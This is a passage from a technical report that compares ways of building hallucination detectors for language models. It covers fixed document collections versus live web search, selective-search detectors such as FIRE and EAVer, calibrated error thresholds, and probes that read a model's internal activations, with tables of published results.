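The finished collection has 100,195 documents. The researchers had each agent search it with BM25 and with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

| Model | Correct answers with BM25 | Correct answers with embeddings |
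|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.7% |

Every model did better with embeddings than with BM25, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the last five models with BM25 and the worst with embeddings. Using one collection and one search program for all models makes a comparison repeatable, but a different search program might still reverse the result.

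GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when it received all the evidence pages directly, so most of its errors in the table came from not finding the right text. Letting it open full documents raised its score with embedding-based search from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Developers of a detector can use the same method by keeping the claims, documents and judge fixed and changing only the search program. The BrowseComp-Plus scores don't apply to detectors, because an agent in this test looks for an answer that the collection is known to contain, whereas a detector also has to recognise claims that no page settles. BrowseComp-Plus has no such cases because the researchers removed every question without complete evidence.

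Chen, Ma and colleagues also tested whether 100,000 documents were enough by adding educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. They describe the expanded collection as ten times larger, but it has 9.77 million documents, about 98 times the original number. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy with embeddings fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while accuracy with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, possibly because more text improves BM25's estimates of how rare each word is.

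The paper concludes that the larger collection doesn't change its findings. Embeddings did stay ahead, but their lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The test also included only two models, both weak, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 and the other strong models would rank in the same order with the larger collection.

### Using a web crawl in place of the web

A detector that scores new output needs a collection broad enough to check previously unseen claims. Several groups have built searchable substitutes for the web from large crawls, which are copies of millions of web pages.

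*RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses MS MARCO V2.1, a set of nearly 11 million pages from Bing. Agents can search it or request a page by its address, much as they could on the live web. DeepResearchGym covers 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, collected in 2022, and more than 180 million from a December 2024 FineWeb snapshot. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) uses 18.4 million ClueWeb22 pages from 100 websites and gives each site its own search index.

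All three projects test research agents. A detector could use the same collections and search programs, since it also sends a query and reads a ranked list. But its operator would have to supply labelled claims and measure how often the collection contains enough evidence to confirm or refute them.

Ning and colleagues compared their ClueWeb22 search with the commercial search that five open systems normally use. The systems wrote reports on 1,000 questions, and a judge model measured how many key points each report covered and whether its citations supported its claims. GPT-Researcher covered 60.6% of the key points with commercial search and 64.7% with ClueWeb22, but its citation score fell from 89.1 to 85.4 out of 100. The systems ranked in nearly the same order with both kinds of search.

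Results for individual questions were much less consistent, especially the citation scores. A report with well-supported claims under one kind of search often had poorly supported ones under the other. Citation scoring is the closest of these measures to what a detector does, so a detector's average scores may stay similar after a move to a fixed collection even if many individual verdicts change. Selvam and Ghosh found the same pattern when switching between commercial providers.

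*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) also found little difference between live and stored pages. Its 380 questions require both a database and a text search, and the researchers tried each one eight times with two agent programs. One program averaged 32.8% success on the live web and 32.4% on the fixed collection, and the other averaged 32.4% and 32.8%. Both programs solved slightly more questions at least once on the live web (59.0% against 56.6%, and 66.3% against 63.4%).

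Both comparisons favour the stored pages because they use questions those pages are likely to answer. Ning and colleagues used questions from Bing's logs that had led people to click on many ClueWeb22 pages, and the other benchmark drew its questions partly from Wikipedia and FineWeb. The stored pages may not cover the claims a chatbot makes. Coverage would probably be worst for claims about obscure subjects, since these ClueWeb22 pages are among the most visited on the web.

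Running such a search takes a lot of storage. DeepResearchGym stores 1,024 numbers per document, so the vectors for 180 million FineWeb documents would need about 740 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The team also offers its search free to researchers and says it responds in under half a second. Using it makes the operator dependent on a university group instead of a company, but the group has published the code for running a private copy. FineWeb is open to everyone, while ClueWeb22 requires a signed agreement that limits it to research.

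### Collections built around the answers

A small collection can make a detector look much better than it is. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this by checking the same 293 claims against two sets of evidence. The small set held only passages that the annotators had selected or answers they had written. The full set held all of Wikipedia for the claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and the large collection of saved web pages for those from AVeriTeC. The same judge read at most eight passages in either case.

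| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small store | 46 passages | 52 passages | 1 to 10 annotators' answers per claim |
| Full store | 20.8 million passages | 20.8 million passages | 55 million passages across 100 claims |
| Accuracy with the small store | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy with the full store | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Change in points | −19.0 | −17.2 | −29.0 |

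These falls are far larger than the judge noise in the same study. They also have different causes.

On Wikipedia claims for which evidence existed, the detector did about as well with the full store, which covers all of Wikipedia, as with the small one. On FEVER, it was right on 56 of 66 such claims with the full store and 57 with the small one. Nearly all the loss came from claims labelled "not enough info", where switching to the full store reduced correct verdicts from 24 of 34 to 6 on FEVER and from 25 of 31 to 8 on FEVER 2.0. For most of these claims, the small store held nothing on the subject, so the lack of evidence was easy to detect. The full store contains plenty of related passages, and the judge treated many of them as proof or disproof.

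Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether some of these new verdicts were justified, so the lower agreement with the labels may overstate the number of errors. The result still matters for hallucination detection because a model's invented detail is often about a real person or place, and a search will return pages on the subject that don't settle the claim. A test with a small store leaves out this difficulty.

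The 29-point fall on AVeriTeC can't be attributed to the size of the store alone. The full store was much larger than the small one, but it also contained ordinary web pages instead of the annotators' own answers, some of which stated the fact-checker's conclusion. The detector scored 36%, while a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%.

Missing pages can't explain the whole fall in correct verdicts either. Correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 among the 39 claims for which the store held every cited page, and from 38 to 23 among the 60 claims with a page missing. The search program rarely found the cited pages even when the store held them, and it delivered all of them to the judge for only six claims.

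Searching more improved results only slightly. An agent that chose its own searches scored 42% on AVeriTeC, but it made about eleven model calls per claim, compared with one for the simple method, and the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the gain. Most of the study's tests used one small model, and a stronger judge might lose less performance.

Other benchmarks remove hard cases. BrowseComp-Plus dropped 436 of its 1,266 original questions (34%), mostly because the researchers couldn't gather complete evidence. Zhong and colleagues kept only questions whose evidence was in their pages, which left 53 for their question-answering test. Removing questions this way is reasonable for comparing agents, but it hides how often the collection would fail on real claims.

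An operator can measure how much coverage they would lose by replacing live search with a fixed collection. They can take 200 random claims from the text they want to score, search for each in the collection and on the live web, and have people mark whether the results settle the claim. If live search settles 160 claims and the collection settles 110, a score based on the collection will mainly reflect what the collection contains.

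### How a fixed collection ages

A fixed collection always returns the same results, but it becomes less suitable every year as its pages go out of date. ClueWeb22 dates from 2022, and pages saved before that December's World Cup final would still support the claim that Argentina hasn't won since 1986. A detector that used ClueWeb22 would probably accept this false claim.

An ageing collection also distorts comparisons between models, because newer models write about newer events. Suppose a detector uses the FineWeb snapshot from December 2024. One model makes 5% of its claims about later events, and a newer model makes 15%. Both are right 90% of the time. If the detector finds support for every true claim about earlier events but for none about later ones, the first model scores 85.5% and the second 76.5%. The newer model scores nine points lower only because more of its claims are about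 events after the snapshot.

One remedy is to score only claims about matters that were settled before the collection's date, and to report how many claims this leaves out. Claims have to be dated by their content, since a model can write in 2026 about events in 1969. Another remedy is to add a new snapshot each year and keep the old ones. The operator can then score an old model's saved answers against both an old and a new snapshot to see how much the change in evidence affects the scores.

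### When live search is still necessary

Someone checking whether a chatbot's answer is true today needs current evidence. A fixed collection gives repeatable results, but these are of little use for this purpose if the evidence is out of date. Such a collection cannot confirm last week's election result or the current number of nuclear reactors in the United States.

Live search also exposes a detector to problems it will meet in practice, such as pages that fail to load, search engines that block requests, and pages published to mislead search engines. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that their stores contain no text written to mislead the search program and no documents published after the claim. A detector that does well on such a clean collection can still fail on the web.

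There is some evidence that agents benefit from live search during training. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) compared small open agents on 1,176 questions. Three agents trained with stored or simulated web pages had average scores of 19% to 51%, while those trained on the live web averaged 57% to 71%. But the agents also differed in their training data and methods, so live search may not be the main reason for the gap. The agents answered questions, and a hallucination detector may not benefit in the same way.

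### Comparing the options

The table assumes that the operator saves the search program and index along with any fixed collection.

| Option | Same results later? | Freshness | Coverage | Cost | Can it score new claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial search API | No | Hours or days behind events | Usually the widest | A fee for each search | Yes |
| SearXNG on the operator's machine | No | Depends on the outside engines | Several engines, any of which may block queries | No search fee, but needs upkeep | Yes |
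| Wikipedia snapshot | Yes | Date of the snapshot | Good for well-known subjects, poor for obscure ones | Low | Yes, within its coverage |
| Large web crawl, such as ClueWeb22 or FineWeb | Yes | 2022 or December 2024 for these two | Broad, but with gaps that nobody has measured for detectors | Large storage, or a free service run by others | Yes, except on later events |
| Pages stored for each claim, as in AVeriTeC | Yes, with the same version | Date of each claim | Hundreds of pages per claim, some of them missing | Free to use, expensive to build | No |

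A detector can search a dated snapshot first and use live search only for claims that the snapshot leaves undecided or that concern later events. This reduces the number of paid searches and the share of verdicts that can change over time. Zhao and colleagues' detector works similarly, searching a Wikipedia page first and then Google.

The operator should report verdicts based on the snapshot separately from those based on live search. If the snapshot is enough to check 700 of 1,000 claims, a later run can repeat the searches for those 700 exactly, and only the other 300 depend on what the search engine returns that day. Verdicts based on the snapshot can still rely on outdated evidence, as in the World Cup example, so the operator should also check a sample of them with live search.

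## Detectors that search less or not at all

Many claims in a chatbot's answer are so ordinary that the judge can check them from memory. A detector that searches only for the rest costs less, and a change in the search engine can affect fewer of its verdicts. But it is hard to know when to trust the judge's memory, because judges that work without evidence tend to accept false claims.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

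FIRE, the detector built by Xie and colleagues, leaves this choice to the judge.

1. The judge receives the claim and either gives a verdict or, if it isn't confident, writes a search query.
2. FIRE sends the query to Google through a search API and adds the snippets to the evidence.
3. The judge again chooses between a verdict and another query, this time with the evidence in its prompt.
4. When the number of searches reaches a preset limit, the judge has to give a verdict.

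The table shows how much this saved compared with SAFE when Xie and colleagues ran both on their 559 test claims. The last three columns show F1 on the false claims in each of the three lists. The number of searches can be calculated from the price of about $0.001 per search.

| | Model cost | Search cost | Searches per claim | FacTool | FELM | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
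| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o | $1.70 | – | 0 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o-mini | $0.11 | – | 0 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Xie and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with the average of several older detectors. With GPT-4o as judge, it cut them by factors of 1.9 and 4.9 compared with SAFE alone.

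FIRE was about as accurate as SAFE overall, but partly because the tests included easy claims. On two of the three lists of claims, GPT-4o did slightly better without search. On FacTool's list, which contains rarer facts, removing search lowered F1 from 0.68 to 0.57. A detector that checks obscure claims would have to search more often, so it would save less.

The judge's confidence also depends on its instructions. When Xie and colleagues stopped GPT-4o-mini from writing out its reasoning, its confidence dropped and the search cost rose from $0.20 to $0.59, while accuracy fell slightly on most measures. Editing the prompt may therefore change how often the detector searches.

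On harder claims, a second search gave mixed results. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested a detector modelled on FIRE that always read a few passages first and could then search for more. It searched again for 25% of the AVeriTeC claims and 31% of the climate claims. Compared with a single search, this gave six more correct verdicts on the 63 AVeriTeC claims, raising accuracy to 47.6%, but two fewer on the 55 climate claims, lowering it to 56.4%.

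### One search for several claims

A response often makes several claims about the same person or event, so a detector that checks them one at a time keeps retrieving the same pages. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reduced this work by training a small model to extract and check all the claims in a text together, using evidence from Google.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that also decides when to search. The model lists the claims in a response, groups them by subject, and marks its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches for the group, writes a short summary of the results, and uses the summary to check all the group's claims. It averaged 3.1 searches per response, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore, 37.7 for FIRE and 106.9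 for SAFE.

On a test set with human labels, EAVer had a macro-F1 of 74.1, and the best earlier detector, FIRE, had 69.3. The two detectors were partly judged on different claims, which weakens the comparison. The score covers only claims whose wording resembles a claim on the annotators' list, and FIRE's claims matched that list much less often. On a second test set, SAFE and FIRE have almost identical scores on all three measures, which is unlikely for systems that search so differently and may be an error in the table.

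EAVer's confidence marks predicted accuracy poorly. Its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence ones and 80% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims can seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, pages about Einstein's Nobel Prize mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it, so a claim with the wrong year is easy to accept.

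Stronger models are still too lenient. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in the human-labeled set and 69% of those in the other set. EAVer accepted fewer, but still 36% and 42%.

### Two thresholds and a limit on errors

FIRE and EAVer rely on the judge's assessment of its own confidence. Badshah and colleagues instead compute a confidence score and use labelled examples to set the minimum score required. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, such as 20%, and the detector gives no verdict when it can't stay within that limit.

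Their measure is the entropy of the judge's verdict. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer "True", then

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

U is close to 0 when the judge strongly favours either verdict and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.99, U is 0.06, and at p = 0.7 it is 0.61. The operator needs a judge that returns these probabilities, which some commercial models don't.

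The detector then applies two thresholds, t₁ and t₂.

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If U is at most t₁, the detector accepts the verdict.
2. If not, the detector searches for the question, and the judge gives a new verdict with the top three results in its prompt. If the new U is at most t₂, the detector accepts this verdict.
3. Otherwise, the detector abstains and leaves the answer for a person to check.

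To set the thresholds, the operator runs both kinds of verdict on labelled examples. For each pair of thresholds, a program counts the accepted verdicts, m, and the errors among them, w. A low error rate on the examples could be luck, so the program calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound is below the limit α if, at a true error rate of α, the chance of seeing w or fewer errors would be under 5%:

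P(X ≤ w) = Σ C(m, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)^(m − i) < 0.05, summed over i = 0 to w

Suppose an operator has 200 labelled claims and wants an error rate of at most 20% among accepted verdicts. One pair of thresholds accepts 60 verdicts from memory, of which 6 are wrong, and 40 after a search, of which 7 are wrong. That makes 13 errors among 100 accepted verdicts. If the true error rate were 20%, there would be a 4.7% chance of 13 or fewer errors, so the pair passes. With 14 errors the chance would be 8.0%, and the pair would fail even though its observed error rate is 14%. The safety margin is smaller for larger samples. With 1,000 accepted verdicts, a pair can have about 178 errors and still pass.

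Of all the pairs that pass, the program picks the one that accepts the most verdicts. This weakens the guarantee, because the 5% applies to one pair fixed in advance, and searching through many pairs makes a bad one more likely to pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues also tested a stricter version that divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With 1,000 labelled examples there can be up to a million pairs, in which case a pair that accepts 100 verdicts can pass with at most one error, instead of 13.

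### How much searching adds

The table shows the share of verdicts the detector could accept at a 20% limit when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. Badshah and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random splits of 2,000 questions from each collection.

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 59% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Memory, then search | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
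| Memory, then search, with the stricter thresholds | 93% | 5% | 100% | 30% |

On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, searching raised the share from 7% to 82%. But the stricter thresholds, which make the guarantee hold for the chosen pair, lowered it to 5%. Badshah and colleagues point out that this correction is too severe, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts. The average error rate also stayed within the limit without the correction. The 82% therefore describes the experiment's results well, but the proof doesn't cover it.

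On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came from the different prompt and a second chance to pass, rather than from the web pages. In a control test, the judge received the prompt for the second step without search results. The detector could then accept 57% of verdicts, compared with 5% from memory alone and 74% with real results. According to the paper's text, versions without retrieval reached at most 7%, which contradicts its own table. There is no such control test for NQ-Open, but search clearly helped there, raising the judge's accuracy from 54% to 79%.

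The number of searches saved depends on the judge model. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the questions without searching, but the smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. Both relied mainly on search for HotpotQA and NQ-Open.

### What the error limit assumes

The calculation assumes that every accepted verdict has the same chance of error, in the labelled examples and in later use. For verdicts that rely on search, the proof also assumes that the question alone determines the evidence, so the same query must always return the same results. Live search doesn't meet this condition. Badshah and colleagues say the guarantee applies only to the search results used for calibration, although the error limit still holds if new results lead to errors at the same rate. It held in their rerun three months later.

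The detector cannot detect when this stops being true. If a search engine began to return wrong results, the judge might rely on them and still assign high confidence to its verdicts. An operator can guard against this by running the detector on a small set of freshly labelled claims before each use and applying the same test to its errors.

A change in the judge or in the model that wrote the answers also requires new calibration. This is a serious drawback for a detector that scores new models, since the operator would first have to label some of each model's answers. The labeling method also affects how many verdicts the detector accepts. When Badshah and colleagues used a small language model to compare answers with the reference answers, the detector accepted 56% of NQ-Open verdicts, with Qwen3-14B as judge and a 15% limit. When they counted only exact matches as correct, it accepted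 none, because correct answers in different words were labeled wrong.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Some detectors, such as probes, need no search when they run. As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers can indicate whether the subject is familiar to the model. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate the chance that the text is false.

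Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. The simplest version calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at a late layer of the model, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability, p. The score of a name or date is the highest p among its tokens, because the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model itself.

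Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUC of 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the LoRA version caught 72% of hallucinated ones.

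A probe needs access to the model's internal activations, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide to customers. But another model's text can be run through an open model and scored by a probe on that open model. Obeso and colleagues tested this among five open models and found that it usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

### Labels made with web search

Obeso and colleagues used web search to label the thousands of long answers needed to train these probes. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and other details in each answer, searched for them, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The probes therefore learned from a search-based detector that shares SAFE's flaw of treating missing evidence as a sign of falsehood.

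They checked the labels in two ways. A person who independently searched the web agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a second test, they inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 details, of which 200 are false.

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled supported |
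|---|---|---|
| 200 false details | 161 | 39 |
| 800 true details | 126 | 674 |

About 44% of the details labelled hallucinated would be true. If these mistakes are random, a probe can still learn a useful pattern from thousands of examples, but systematic mistakes are worse. For example, if searches often fail to find true facts about little-known people, the probe may learn to flag little-known people. The test labels came from the same system, so the AUC of 0.90 measures agreement with Claude's searches, and a probe that reproduced the searches' mistakes would score well.

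The labels also reflect the web as it was on the day of the search. Later corrections to a page don't change the labels or a probe already trained on them. This makes a probe useful for comparisons over time, because a search provider can't alter its evidence between runs. Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled data, so others can train probes without repeating the searches. Updating a probe with new labels requires live search again, and the new probe's scores may not be comparable with the old one's.

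### Newer results from 2026

A detector with a higher AUC doesn't always catch more errors in practice. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the open model Gemma 3 12B with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. The probe that classified claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, where Gemini had already marked the passages to check. In use, another probe had to find the passages first. At the chosen threshold, 85% of the flagged passages were hallucinated according to Gemini, but the system caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

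Prasad and colleagues used further probes to reward Gemma for correcting its mistakes. They estimate that these rewards cost about $3,800 to compute, and that having Gemini grade every correction with web search would have cost $344,000. Developers want probes for training because of this difference in cost, since a model may need millions of grades.

Choosing a threshold is a separate difficulty. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) found that its detector with the highest AUC lost much of its accuracy on Gemma with a fixed threshold, because the threshold didn't carry over between datasets.

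*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison with search, covering 18 methods tested on nine sets of claims with three small open models. INTRA, the method it introduces, combines probes from a model's middle layers. It was trained on questions with stored answers, so its training labels contain no search errors.

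| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.733 |
| The same small models, asked for a score without search | 0.720 |
| The same small models, asked for a score with five Google results | 0.775 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.840 |

INTRA performed almost as well as search and took about a twentieth of the computing time. However, GPT-4.1 did better without search than the small models did with it, so using a stronger judge may help more than examining a weak model's internal activity. Several older probes did well only on claims like those they were designed for. One averaged 0.733 on one model and 0.587 on another. In the five languages with enough claims to analyze separately, the best method for each scored only 0.59 to 0.71.

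### New events and shared mistakes

Neither a probe nor a judge that doesn't search can confirm an event that happened after the model's training. Such a judge might reject a new count of US nuclear reactors because its training data contained the old one. Selective search doesn't reliably prevent this error, because a judge that is confident in an outdated fact won't search. The operator can require the detector to search for any claim about a date after training or a number that changes, even when the judge is confident.

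Xie and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Badshah and colleagues didn't separately measure accuracy on events that happened after the judge was trained, so their results may make selective search look safer than it is for recent news. Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models state correct facts that the probe's own model doesn't know. Facts that emerged after that model was trained would pose the same problem.

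A judge model can also make the same mistake as the model it checks. Qwen3-8B answered "Steve Carell" when asked who voices the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The correct answer is Johnny Depp. Qwen3-14B, judging without a search, accepted "Steve Carell" and described it as a well-documented fact. It corrected its verdict after a search.

Without search, Qwen3-8B judged its own PopQA answers with 44% accuracy, worse than random guessing, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 68% on the same answers. But a judge from the same family can do about as well as one from another family. Qwen3-14B scored 65% on these answers, and on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as the Qwen judges. Using a judge from a different family is a reasonable precaution, though models trained on similar web pages can still share errors.

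An operator can check for both problems by running searches on a random sample of the claims that the judge settled from memory. If many verdicts change, the detector needs to search more often.
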